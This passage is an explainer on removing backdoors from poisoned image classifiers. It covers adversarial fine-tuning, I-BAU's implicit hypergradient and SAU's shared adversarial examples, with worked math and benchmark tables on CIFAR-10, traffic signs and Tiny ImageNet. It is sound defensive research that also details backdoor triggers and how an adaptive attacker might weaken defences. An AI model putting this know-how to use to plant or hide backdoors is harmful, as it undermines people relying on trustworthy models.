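The image moves four times as far along the trigger axis as along the real one, because the model is four times as sensitive to the trigger. Its score is now about 1.06, which is wrong. In effect, the defender has added half a trigger without knowing what the trigger is.

The defender now trains on x′ with its correct label, "not the target class". With the logistic loss, a standard measure of error for yes-or-no decisions, one step of size 1 changes the weights as follows:

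$$w \leftarrow w - \sigma(w\cdot x')\,x', \qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here σ(1.06) is about 0.74, so w becomes about (1.65, 3.64) and the score of the triggered image falls from 3 to about 1.99. Four more steps on the same example bring w to about (3.06, 2.86) and the score to about −0.20, so the model no longer predicts the target class even when the whole trigger is present.

Five training steps on the clean image (−1, 0) would have left the triggered score at about 2.03. The trigger's weight would still be 4, because training on an image without the trigger cannot change it. Training on x′ reduced that weight, but only to 2.86. Much of the improvement came from the real feature, whose weight grew enough to override the trigger.

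### How this differs from standard robustness training

Both procedures train a model on adversarial examples with labels, but they try to solve different problems.

| | Standard robustness training | Adversarial training to remove a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Usually an untrained network | A finished backdoored model |
| Perturbation sought | Any allowed change that raises the loss | A change that has the trigger's effect |
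| Data needed | A full training set, often with extra images | A small clean set, often about 5% of the size of the training set |
| Measure of success | Accuracy on adversarial examples within the budget | Low ASR, with high ACC and R-ACC |
| What counts as failure | Some change within the budget still fools the model | The trigger still works, or clean accuracy has dropped too far |

Removing a backdoor can take much less data than standard adversarial training. Standard adversarial training benefits substantially from more training images and from high-quality synthetic ones, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025). For CIFAR-10, Mu and colleagues used about 2,500 clean images. So few can be enough probably because the backdoored model already classifies clean images well and has one association to unlearn, whereas a robust model must resist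 changes in every direction around every image.

Backdoor repair and adversarial robustness also have different standards for clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 models under AutoAttack, a strong suite of attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their accuracy ranged from 27% to 64% under attack and from 82% to 94% on clean images. A clean accuracy of 82% can be acceptable in a model built to resist adversarial examples, but it would be a poor result for a backdoor repair that started from 94%.

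A repaired model can stop responding to its trigger and still be vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples. Conversely, the networks that Weng and colleagues trained adversarially became more robust to such examples but still responded to their triggers.

There is no sharp boundary between the procedures, though. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, point out that if the defender keeps attacking and retraining the model, the process gradually becomes standard adversarial training as the backdoor fades. In the two-feature model, for example, a fresh attack after the five repair steps would move the image slightly further along the real feature than along the trigger.

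### Do adversarial examples land on the target label?

Mu and colleagues attacked backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts as success. In a clean network, the wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the other nine classes, at about 11% each. In networks with a WaNet backdoor, more than 40% of the adversarial examples were classified as the backdoor's target label, whichever of the ten classes that was. The target label was also the most common wrong answer for BadNets-style patches, Blended and SIG, and on the German traffic signs.

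They then compared these images' features, which are the numbers the network computes just before its final classification layer. For 10,000 images, they measured the average distance between the features of adversarial examples and those of triggered images. A smaller distance means the network represents the two kinds of image more similarly.

| Attack | Distance for a clean model's adversarial examples | Distance for a backdoored model's adversarial examples |
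|---|---|---|
| SIG | 135.91 | 78.18 |
| Blended | 124.22 | 75.09 |
| Input-aware | 40.42 | 28.66 |
| WaNet | 48.13 | 15.85 |

Mu and colleagues suspect that planting a backdoor creates neurons that respond strongly to the trigger, and that an adversarial attack tends to activate these neurons because doing so is an easy way to change the model's answer.

### The argument for a linear model

They also analysed a linear classifier, which gives each class j a weight vector w_j and picks the class with the highest score w_j·x. The attacker adds a fixed pattern P to ℓ training images of the target class t. The analysis assumes that clean images contain nothing of P, or in geometric terms that P is perpendicular to all of them. The weights after training then split into two parts:

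$$w_j = v_j + u_j P$$

The vector v_j handles clean images, and the number u_j measures how strongly class j responds to the trigger. Mu and colleagues prove that the v_j stay fairly close to the weights of a clean model, that u_t is positive, and that u_j is zero or negative for every other class. Poisoning more images strengthens the response to the trigger but can distort the clean weights more.

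Now let an attacker look for a small perturbation r that raises the target class's score relative to the score of the true class y, averaged over all the images from other classes. Because the model is linear, adding r changes this average by

$$r\cdot(\alpha P+\bar v)$$

where α is the average of u_t − u_y and v̄ is the average of v_t − v_y. The best perturbation of a given length therefore points along αP + v̄, and the share of its length that lies along the trigger is

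$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|}=\frac{\alpha|P|}{\sqrt{\alpha^2|P|^2+|\bar v|^2}}$$

In the two-feature example, α|P| is 4 and |v̄| is 1, so the share is 4/√17, or about 97%.

The general guarantee is much weaker. Mu and colleagues derive a minimum for this share, but it never rises above about 0.38, however many images the attacker poisons. A perturbation with that share would be more than 67 degrees away from the trigger. The theorem therefore guarantees a noticeable trigger component, but their conclusion that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger needs further evidence.

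The attack in the proof also differs from the one in the experiments. It uses a single perturbation for all images and aims for the target class, while the experimental attack used a separate perturbation for each image and counted any wrong answer as a success. The theorem helps explain why an attack aimed at the target class would use the trigger, but it doesn't explain why an untargeted attack would lead to that class rather than any of the other eight wrong ones.

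### Networks in which the pattern is weak or absent

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports the opposite result on CIFAR-10. The experiments used ResNet-18, a common image network, and untargeted PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. The target label was among the least common wrong answers, and for the WaNet backdoor only 1.03% of the adversarial examples received it. The paper's explanation is that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest class boundary, and for most images the region created by the backdoor is not the nearest.

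Several differences could account for the conflict. The WaNet backdoor in these tests had an ASR of only 60%, compared with 99.5% in the networks of Mu and colleagues, so there was less of a shortcut to exploit. This cannot fully explain the conflict, because BadNets had an ASR of 97% and also showed no bias towards the target label. The networks in these tests were also pretrained on ImageNet, and their clean accuracy was about 79%, compared with about 94% for those of Mu and colleagues. Finally, Mu and colleagues chose the settings of the adversarial attack separately for each backdoor, which a defender could not do without knowing which backdoor was present.

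When the attack aimed at the target label, the network predicted that label on at least 97% of images for BadNets, Blended and WaNet, but on only 22% for the input-aware backdoor. A defender who does not know the target label could try each class in turn. However, reaching the label does not prove that the attack used the backdoor. The attack may have made the network classify a cat as a dog by exploiting the ordinary features of dogs.

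In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested a different type of network, which processes an image as a sequence of small tiles. They ran five steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255 on 3,200 images per model. The table shows the percentage of these attacked images that received the target label when the poisoning ratio was 10%. An even spread over the classes would give about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. BPP is an attack whose trigger reduces the number of colour levels in the image.

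| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 19.6% | 7.6% |
| Blended | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| WaNet | 37.6% | 4.0% |
| SSBA | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| BPP | 20.5% | 41.5% |
| Trojan | 17.8% | 0.7% |

On CIFAR-10, every backdoor's target class received more than an even share of the adversarial examples, but none reached the 40% that Mu and colleagues had seen. On CIFAR-100, only BPP clearly attracted adversarial examples to its target class. The target classes for BadNets and WaNet received more than the even share of 1%, but some classes with no backdoor received similar numbers. The results also vary by dataset in ways that are hard to predict. SSBA's target class received almost none of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-100 but 69.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

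Karayalçin and colleagues also checked whether the adversarial examples that reached the target label did so through the backdoor. They knew the triggers, so they could compute the average change a trigger makes to the network's internal activity at each layer. They compared this with the change each adversarial perturbation makes, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

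In a middle layer of the CIFAR-100 models, the average similarity for WaNet was 0.72 among images that reached the target label and −0.18 among the others. For BPP, the figures were 0.84 and 0.21. For BadNets, both were 0.08, probably because its trigger, a bright patch, lies far outside the budget of 8/255.

For BadNets, the two groups differed only in the final layers. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the predicted class, since images that a network puts in the same class tend to have similar features in those layers. Their point also applies to the feature distances that Mu and colleagues measured just before the final layer. Some of the fall from 48.13 to 15.85 for WaNet may have occurred only because the network put both kinds of image in the target class. The similarity in the middle layers is better evidence that attacks on WaNet models use the backdoor.

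*InverTune* (2025) reports that, in models that learn to match images with text, adversarial examples shifted predictions towards the target class, but their features stayed far from those of triggered images. Its defence uses this shift to identify the target label, by finding the class whose share of the predictions rises most under attack. A strong shift is thus a useful warning sign, but the ResNet-18 results show that its absence is not evidence that a model is clean.

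### Adversarial fine-tuning step by step

AFT begins with the backdoored weights θ′ and a small set of clean images with correct labels. For each image x with label y, the defender runs an untargeted attack on the backdoored model to find a perturbation within the budget:

$$r_x=\arg\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta', x+r, y)$$

The defender then fine-tunes the model on the perturbed images, starting from θ′ and keeping the correct labels:

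$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,y)} L(\theta, x+r_x, y)$$

The defender then briefly fine-tunes the model on the unperturbed clean images to recover accuracy. The standard min-max training of Mądry and colleagues repeats the attack as the weights change. AFT computes its perturbations once, against the backdoored model, because the defender wants to find that model's weakness. It computes a separate perturbation for each image, whereas some later methods search for universal perturbations or shared adversarial examples.

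The fine-tuning repairs the model because the perturbed images have correct labels. The attacker's poisoned images all paired the trigger with one target label. If the perturbed images have trigger-like features, those features now appear on cats labelled "cat", ships labelled "ship" and so on. The features no longer predict any particular class, so connecting them to the target label does not reduce the training loss.

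In an early version of their paper, Mu and colleagues reported that AFT reduced ASR on CIFAR-10 to an average of 2.4%, using clean data equal to 5% of the training set. In the later version, with a poisoning ratio of 10%, the same procedure left ASR between 0.5% and 1.4% for five attacks, with ACC between 93.0% and 94.3%. This table compares AFT with ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data for some of these attacks.

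| Dataset | Attack | Original ASR | ASR, ordinary fine-tuning | ASR, AFT | ACC, ordinary fine-tuning | ACC, AFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 100% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 85.8% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 99.5% | 12.8% | 0.5% | 93.4% | 94.3% |
| Traffic signs | Blended | 99.9% | 40.1% | 1.7% | 90.7% | 94.6% |
| Traffic signs | SIG | 95.8% | 36.3% | 1.8% | 91.6% | 94.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BadNets | 99.9% | 99.3% | 1.7% | 57.0% | 63.2% |
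| Tiny ImageNet | WaNet | 99.9% | 77.5% | 5.3% | 58.0% | 60.5% |

The Tiny ImageNet rows are the best evidence that the adversarial examples matter, because ordinary fine-tuning barely weakened the BadNets backdoor there. On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor on its own, so AFT had less to add. The results of ordinary fine-tuning depend heavily on the set-up. In one test in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), it also used 5% clean data but left ASR at 82.22%. AFT's apparent advantage over ordinary fine-tuning can therefore be slight or enormous.

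AFT has an advantage over defences that reconstruct a single trigger. In the CIFAR-10 tests, Neural Cleanse left the input-aware and WaNet backdoors at their original ASRs of about 99%, because their triggers differ from image to image. AFT reduced both to about 1% or less. ASR after AFT was also about 1% or lower for all five attacks when the attacker sent each class to the next one in the list instead of using a single target label.

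The result for BadNets is harder to explain. If small perturbations cannot imitate a bright patch, as the vision transformer results suggest, the model should not learn much about the patch from them. The training may weaken the model's general tendency to predict the target label. Or it may increase the weight of the real features until they override the trigger, as they partly did in the two-feature example. Mu and colleagues' tests do not separate these explanations from their own. A low ASR after AFT shows that the patch no longer works, but it is weak evidence that the attack had found the patch.

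### When no clean images are available

Mu and colleagues also tried AFT with images drawn at random from the poisoned training data. It still worked when the poisoning ratio was 1%. At 10%, even when they stopped the fine-tuning early, ASR was between 14% and 28% and ACC was only about 70%.

The two-feature model suggests why. Suppose the fine-tuning set includes the poisoned image (−1, 1) with the false label "target class". An attack designed to lower the target score removes part of the trigger, changing the image to about (−1.12, 0.51). One training step on the attacked image with the false label raises the trigger's weight from 4 to about 4.14. Without the attack, the same step would raise it only to about 4.05, so the attack makes this poisoned image more harmful.

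At 1% poisoning, the clean images easily outweigh such steps. But each poisoned image has a larger effect on the weights as the repair succeeds, because the model fits the false label less well. Once the weights reach (3.06, 2.86), one step on an attacked copy of the same poisoned image would raise the trigger's weight by about 0.60. This growing effect would explain why stopping early helps.

The later version of the method adds a filter after each round of repair. The defender compares the outputs of the repaired and backdoored models on every training image and keeps the images on which they agree most, since the output on a poisoned image should change once the backdoor weakens. With this filter and a poisoning ratio of 10%, ASR on CIFAR-10 fell below 2% for four of the five attacks, and ACC was at least 93%. The fifth attack, BadNets, still had an ASR of 11.3%. Mu and colleagues attribute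 this to poisoned images that the filter missed, since a few examples with a visible patch are enough to plant a backdoor.

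## Which adversarial perturbations should the model be trained to resist?

Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model on any small change that makes the backdoored model misclassify a clean image. Many of these changes have nothing to do with the trigger, so resisting them can reduce clean accuracy without weakening the backdoor. Two later "unlearning" methods (which train a model to drop an association it has learned) restrict the search to changes that behave more like a trigger. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU), which searches for one perturbation that raises the loss on all the clean images together. Wei and colleagues introduced Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), which searches for perturbations that lead the backdoored model and the model under repair to the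 same wrong answer.

### One perturbation for every image

I-BAU starts from a backdoored model and n clean images with correct labels. It tries to solve this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C} H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

In the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, the maximum is inside the average, so every image gets its own perturbation. Here the maximum is outside the average, so a single perturbation δ of size at most C has to raise the average loss over all the images. A change that exploits one cat's fur to make it look like a dog will probably do little to a picture of a ship, whereas a yellow square that triggers a backdoor affects both pictures.

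I-BAU searches for perturbations that raise the loss on the correct label, because the defender does not know the attacker's target label. This also lets it handle several target labels at once. Neural Cleanse solves a version of the same problem when it reconstructs a trigger, but it searches each class separately and assumes that only a few classes are targets.

Zeng and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a shared perturbation should need less clean data. For a linear classifier, they bound how much worse the model can do on new triggered images than on the images used in the repair. The main term in this bound is

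$$\frac{2\,C_\theta(\chi+C)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where C_θ limits the size of the weights and χ limits the size of the images. The corresponding bound for separate perturbations contains an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of values in an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the factor is about 55. The bound for deep networks is looser, but an experiment with a ResNet-18 showed the expected effect of more data. The gap between the two error rates was 1.67 percentage points with 500 clean images and 0.35 with 5,000.

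### Why simple alternation is unstable

An obvious algorithm alternates between finding a universal perturbation with an existing method and updating the weights on the perturbed images. Zeng and colleagues ran it 20 times on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor. The attack success rate tended to fall, but slowly and erratically, and the runs differed widely.

They attribute part of this to the search. The existing method computes a perturbation for each image and adds the results. If one image's perturbation brightens a pixel and another's darkens it, the two changes cancel.

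The weight update is also unreliable. Adversarial training treats the perturbation as a constant when it computes the gradient for the weights, although a different set of weights would have led the search to a different perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if δ* is the exact solution of the inner problem:

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|\le C} H(\delta,\theta)=\nabla_\theta H(\delta^{*},\theta)$$

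A few gradient steps on a deep network do not reach the exact maximum, so the equation may not hold. Zeng and colleagues also object that the theorem requires a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. More general versions of the theorem do not require convexity, so the inexact search is the more serious problem.

### The implicit hypergradient

Let δ(θ) be the perturbation that the search returns when the weights are θ. By the chain rule, the loss at that perturbation changes with the weights as follows:

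$$\nabla_\theta\, H(\delta(\theta),\theta)=\frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta}+J^{\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial \delta},\qquad J=\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}$$

The direct term, ∂H/∂θ, is the ordinary gradient with the perturbation held fixed. Simple alternation uses only this term. The matrix J, called the response Jacobian, describes how each value in the perturbation changes with each weight. The whole expression is a hypergradient, a gradient that takes account of the solution to an inner problem.

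Computing J by tracing every step of the search would take a great deal of memory. Zeng and colleagues instead use the fact that the slope of the loss is zero at a maximum inside the permitted region, so ∂H/∂δ = 0. If this remains true as the weights change, differentiating it with respect to θ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial\delta^2}\,J+\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial\delta\,\partial\theta}=0
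\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
J=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial\delta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial\delta\,\partial\theta}$$

The hypergradient is "implicit" because J comes from this condition and not from the path the search took.

The formula for J assumes that ∂H/∂δ is zero. If it were exactly zero, the correction J⊤∂H/∂δ would be zero too, and the ordinary gradient would be enough. The correction in I-BAU therefore matters only when that assumption is slightly false. Zeng and colleagues defend the approximation by analogy with other second-order optimisation methods, which usually tolerate errors in the second derivatives.

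A one-dimensional example shows how the correction can help. Suppose the loss is H(δ, θ) = θδ − δ²/2. The worst perturbation is δ = θ, where the loss is θ²/2, so the true gradient of the maximum is θ. Let θ be 4, and suppose the search stops halfway, at δ = 2. The direct term equals δ, so it is 2, half the true gradient. At this point ∂H/∂δ = θ − δ = 2, and the formula gives J = 1. The correction is therefore 1 × 2 = 2, which brings the sum to the true gradient of 4. The correction is exact here because the loss is quadratic, but it is only approximate for a neural network.

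Each round of I-BAU has five steps:

1. Set the shared perturbation δ to zero.
2. Take several gradient steps that increase H, keeping the size of δ within C.
3. Approximate the correction J⊤∂H/∂δ.
4. Add the correction to the direct gradient.
5. Move the weights a small step against this sum.

The third step requires only the product of J⊤ with one vector, so the algorithm never builds J. For CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million weights, J would have about 36 billion entries. Zeng and colleagues approximated the product with five iterations of an iterative solver. They estimate that the correction needs at most about twice the memory of an ordinary gradient, regardless of how many steps the search takes.

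The I-BAU paper proves that the error in the hypergradient shrinks as the inner search runs for more steps. The proof assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped as a function of the perturbation. Deep networks do not satisfy this assumption, so the evidence that I-BAU works on them comes from experiments.

### I-BAU's original tests

Zeng and colleagues used a small VGG-style network, a poisoning ratio of 20% and 5,000 clean images for the repair. They limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values) to 10. They counted a repair as successful if ASR fell below 20%, which is lenient compared with the 1% or 2% that later papers often report.

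On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the attack success rate for seven triggers, each with one target label, from at least 98% to between 3.4% and 18.3%. Clean accuracy fell from about 85% to between 82% and 84%. In another attack, the trigger made the model classify images from each class as the next class in the list. Adversarial training reduced this attack's success rate from 85.0% to 10.5% and clean accuracy from 86.4% to 80.3%. Neural Cleanse left the attack success rate at 82.9% because every class was a target.

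The CIFAR-10 figures come from the round in which I-BAU's ACC had fallen about as much as the most effective rival's. This makes the comparison fairer, but a defender with only one method would not know to stop at that round. The results on German traffic signs avoid this problem because they all use 100 rounds. ASR was at most 5.1% in the eight tests, and ACC was slightly higher than before the repair.

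I-BAU usually needed only one round when there was a single target class. It took 6.8 seconds on average to bring the attack success rate below 20% on CIFAR-10, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. When Zeng and colleagues planted seven triggers with seven different targets in one CIFAR-10 model, I-BAU needed more than 200 rounds. The average attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 13.0%, but clean accuracy also fell from 86.0% to 77.4%.

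They then reduced the number of clean images. These tests used a watermark from the Trojan attack as the trigger, and the undefended model had an ACC of 84.9% and an ASR of almost 100%.

| Clean images | ACC, I-BAU | ASR, I-BAU | ACC, Neural Cleanse | ASR, Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 82.2% | 7.0% | 78.4% | 6.5% |
| 500 | 80.1% | 5.2% | 78.2% | 25.7% |
| 100 | 76.9% | 4.0% | 84.1% | 99.9% |

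With 100 images, or about ten per class, I-BAU still removed the backdoor, though clean accuracy fell by eight points. The other defences either left the backdoor in place or lost more accuracy. But this test used a Trojan trigger, and Zeng and colleagues observe that I-BAU finds Trojan triggers more easily than other types because the attacker computed them by optimisation. I-BAU might need more data to remove a faint blended trigger.

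They tested different values of the limit C on traffic-sign models with the same kind of trigger, whose norm was 8.7. They advise defenders to choose a large limit, because limits above 8.7 worked well and reduced accuracy only slightly. This advice may not apply to other data, since they report that traffic-sign models lose little accuracy during such a repair, while CIFAR-10 models are particularly sensitive to it.

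### Adversarial examples that both models share

I-BAU uses the fact that a fixed trigger works on many images. SAU instead uses the behaviour of the original backdoored model, which the defender still has.

Wei and colleagues first repaired a Tiny ImageNet model with standard adversarial training on clean images. They treat this as equivalent to AFT, although AFT computes its perturbations only once. They then compared the share of images on which the trigger still worked with the share on which any permitted perturbation could fool the model. The two differed by 96.41 percentage points, so almost all of the vulnerability that the training targeted was unrelated to the backdoor. Clean accuracy dropped considerably, and ASR fluctuated during training.

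To find the perturbations that matter, the method sorts the repaired model's adversarial examples by how the backdoored model classifies them. For example, if a perturbed photograph of a cat leads the repaired model to answer "dog", the method checks which label the backdoored model gives the same photograph.

| Type | Backdoored model's answer | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| I (shared) | The same wrong class | "Dog" |
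| II | The correct class | "Cat" |
| III | A different wrong class | "Ship" |

A trigger that survives the repair makes both the backdoored model and the repaired model output the target label, so it always produces a shared adversarial example. The repair can ignore the other two types because they cannot be successful uses of such a trigger.

### A tighter bound on the backdoor risk

Wei and colleagues turn this observation into an inequality between three risks. Let h_θ(x) and h_b(x) be the repaired and backdoored models' predictions for an image x. Let x_Δ be the triggered version of x, t the target label and S the perturbation set. Each risk is a share of the clean images whose true label y is not t.

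The backdoor risk R_bd is the share on which the trigger still works, so that h_θ(x_Δ) = t. The adversarial risk R_adv is the share for which some perturbation ε in S makes the repaired model wrong, so that h_θ(x + ε) ≠ y. In between is the sub-adversarial risk R_sub, the share for which some ε in S satisfies

$$\begin{cases}
h_\theta(x+\varepsilon)=h_b(x+\varepsilon)\neq y & \text{if the trigger worked on } x \text{ before the repair}\\
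h_\theta(x+\varepsilon)\neq y & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}$$

The key assumption is that the perturbation set contains the change the trigger makes, so x_Δ − x is in S for every clean image. It follows that

$$R_{bd}\ \le\ R_{sub}\ \le\ R_{adv}$$

The first inequality holds because every image that contributes to R_bd also contributes to R_sub. On any image x that contributes to R_bd, the trigger still works after the repair. If it also worked before the repair, both models give x_Δ the same wrong label, t. By the assumption, some ε in S turns x into x_Δ, so x contributes to R_sub. If the trigger did not work before the repair, x_Δ is still an adversarial example for the repaired model, so x contributes to R_sub under its second condition. The second inequality holds because any image that meets either condition has an adversarial example in S, which is all that R_adv requires.

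For example, suppose the trigger worked on all 100 images before the repair and still works on 3. If 40 of the images have a shared adversarial example and 97 have an adversarial example of some kind, the three risks are 3%, 40% and 97%. Reducing the 40% to zero would guarantee that the trigger no longer works on any of these images, even if many of them still had other adversarial examples.

The defender cannot compute R_sub, because this requires knowing the trigger and the target label. SAU therefore applies the first condition to every clean image. The result is no longer a strict upper bound, but the part it can miss is at most the share of images on which the original backdoor failed. That share is about 0.1% for Blended on CIFAR-10 and, in the same tests, about 10% for the WaNet model, which had an ASR of 89.73%. Including images from the target class also dilutes the average slightly.

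### What SAU trains

SAU begins with a copy of the backdoored model and keeps the original fixed as a reference. For every batch of clean images, it searches for adversarial examples that the two models share, then changes the copy so that they stop sharing them.

The search maximises a weighted sum of two scores:

$$\varepsilon^{*}=\arg\max_{\varepsilon\in S}\ \lambda_3 L_{adv}+\lambda_4 L_{share}$$

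$$L_{adv}=\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{CE}(p_\theta(x+\varepsilon),y)+\mathrm{CE}(p_b(x+\varepsilon),y)\big],\qquad L_{share}=-\mathrm{JS}\big(p_\theta(x+\varepsilon),\,p_b(x+\varepsilon)\big)$$

p_θ and p_b are the two models' class probabilities. CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is large when a model assigns the correct label a low probability. Maximising L_adv therefore makes both models misclassify the input. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Maximising L_share keeps the two models' predictions similar.

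Wei and colleagues set λ₃, the weight on L_adv (for making the models wrong), to 0.01 and λ₄, the weight on L_share (for making them agree), to 1. The two models are identical at the start, so L_share is already at its maximum and its gradient is zero. L_adv alone then determines the direction of the search, and its small weight makes no difference because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. L_share becomes more important as the models drift apart.

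The training step then minimises

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(p_\theta(x),y)+\lambda_2 L_{sar},\qquad
L_{sar}=\begin{cases}-\log\big(1-p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x+\varepsilon^{*})\big) & \text{if } \tilde y\neq y\\ 0 & \text{if } \tilde y=y\end{cases}$$

where ỹ is the backdoored model's answer to the perturbed image, and both weights are 1. The first term preserves accuracy on clean images. The second penalises the repaired model for giving ỹ a high probability when ỹ is wrong. If the backdoored model answers "dog" for a perturbed cat and the repaired model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 2.30. At a probability of 0.1, it is about 0.11.

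Standard adversarial training would require the repaired model to answer "cat". SAU just requires it not to answer "dog", because the attack succeeds only if the repaired model gives triggered images the target label, as the backdoored model already does. This weaker requirement reduced clean accuracy less in Wei and colleagues' tests, but it also allows the repaired model to give a different wrong answer.

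In the main tests, the search used five PGD steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This lets each colour value change by up to 51 levels out of 255, compared with the 8 levels usually allowed in robustness training.

### Does the trigger have to be the same on every image?

I-BAU models the trigger as one fixed δ added to every image. SAU only assumes that each image's change is in S, so the change can vary between images. Its bound therefore covers SSBA and input-aware triggers, which differ from image to image. It also covers warping, because the difference between a warped image and the original can be written as changes to pixel values.

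Even simple triggers do not exactly fit I-BAU's formula, which adds the same perturbation δ to every image. A white patch changes dark pixels much more than light ones, and the change from blending also depends on the underlying image. If pixel values are capped at white, a large enough δ in the corner still produces the same white patch on every image. For blending, a single δ can only approximate the average change. I-BAU needs the shared perturbation to have an effect similar to the trigger's, but the two do not have to match exactly.

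I-BAU's restriction to universal perturbations is useful when the trigger is a fixed addition. Wei and colleagues prove that the risk from the worst universal perturbation then also lies between R_bd and R_adv. They also show that counting only universal perturbations that lead both models to the same wrong answer gives an even tighter bound. However, their main experiments use a separate perturbation for each image.

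Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on two triggers that clearly break its assumption. ASR fell from 99.6% to 10.8% for WaNet and from 99.2% to 9.6% for the input-aware attack, and ACC fell by less than two points in both cases. They conclude that I-BAU can work on such triggers in practice, though their theory does not explain why.

### The two methods on the same models

Wei and colleagues compared SAU with I-BAU and five other defences. They tested BackdoorBench's versions of seven attacks on a PreAct-ResNet18 network, with a poisoning ratio of 10% and clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Before the repairs, average ACC was 91.04% and average ASR was 96.91% on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.28% and 99.06% on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives ASR after the repair, except in the last row.

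| Attack | CIFAR-10, I-BAU | CIFAR-10, SAU | Tiny ImageNet, I-BAU | Tiny ImageNet, SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.21% | 1.53% | 98.31% | 0.53% |
| Blended | 13.99% | 6.14% | 92.96% | 0.06% |
| Input-aware | 63.36% | 1.27% | 56.12% | 0.33% |
| Low-frequency | 21.83% | 4.18% | 88.04% | 0.97% |
| SIG | 1.28% | 1.67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| SSBA | 2.17% | 1.79% | 74.77% | 0.11% |
| WaNet | 3.37% | 1.02% | 94.86% | 85.75% |
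| Average ASR | 15.32% | 2.51% | 84.18% | 14.62% |
| Average ACC | 88.87% | 90.41% | 52.62% | 52.51% |

SIG is missing from the Tiny ImageNet columns because it poisons only images of the target class, and each of the 200 classes makes up just 0.5% of the data.

SAU had the lowest average ASR of all seven defences on both datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, its ASR was much lower than I-BAU's against every attack except WaNet, where both defences failed. Excluding WaNet, SAU's average ASR would be 0.4%. The methods were sometimes much closer on German traffic signs. With a second network, VGG19, average ASR was 2.53% for SAU and 3.42% for I-BAU.

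SAU also worked when the attacker had poisoned far more of the data. At poisoning ratios from 10% to 50% on CIFAR-10, the highest ASR after SAU was 11.58% for BadNets, Blended and the low-frequency attack. SAU lost more accuracy when it had very few clean images. With 500, ASR for these attacks was at most 5.41%, and ACC was between 83% and 89%. With 50, ACC was between 67% and 74%, a loss of about 20 points or more. I-BAU lost eight points with 100 images, but its test used a different network, different triggers and a different number of images, so the smaller loss is only weak evidence for the theoretical argument that a shared perturbation needs less data.

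SAU sometimes performed surprisingly worse at a lower poisoning ratio. When Wei and colleagues reduced the ratio to 5%, the low-frequency attack still had an ASR of 44.27% on Tiny ImageNet after SAU. An earlier version of their paper also reports an ASR of 73.47% for SIG on a CIFAR-10 VGG19 model. At a ratio of 10%, SAU had almost eliminated both backdoors in the same networks. The search seems to miss some backdoors for reasons other than trigger size.

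They also tested SAU against an attacker who knows about the defence and adversarially trains the backdoored model to make perturbations resembling the trigger harder to find. SAU still reduced ASR to 4.84% or less in three tests. However, the attacker trained with a budget of 8/255, while SAU searched up to 51/255. An attacker who matched SAU's budget might do better but further reduce the model's clean accuracy, which was already below 80%.

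### Why I-BAU did worse than in its own paper

On CIFAR-10, the two papers agree better than the averages suggest. Zeng and colleagues measured an ASR of 12.96% for Blended after I-BAU, and Wei and colleagues measured 13.99%. For the low-frequency trigger, the figures were 18.30% and 21.83%. BadNets had a lower ASR after I-BAU in the later test than in the original. I-BAU met the original 20% standard in five of the seven later tests and narrowly missed it in a sixth.

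The large disagreement on CIFAR-10 is over the input-aware attack, which has an ASR of 9.58% in one paper and 63.36% in the other. Without this attack, I-BAU's average in the later test would be 7.3%, not 15.3%. I-BAU looks for one shared perturbation, but this attack's trigger varies from image to image. That mismatch may make I-BAU less reliable without making it fail every time. When Wei and colleagues lowered the poisoning ratio to 5%, I-BAU reduced the same attack's ASR to 7.63%. It also worked well on CIFAR-10 against SSBA and WaNet, whose triggers vary too.

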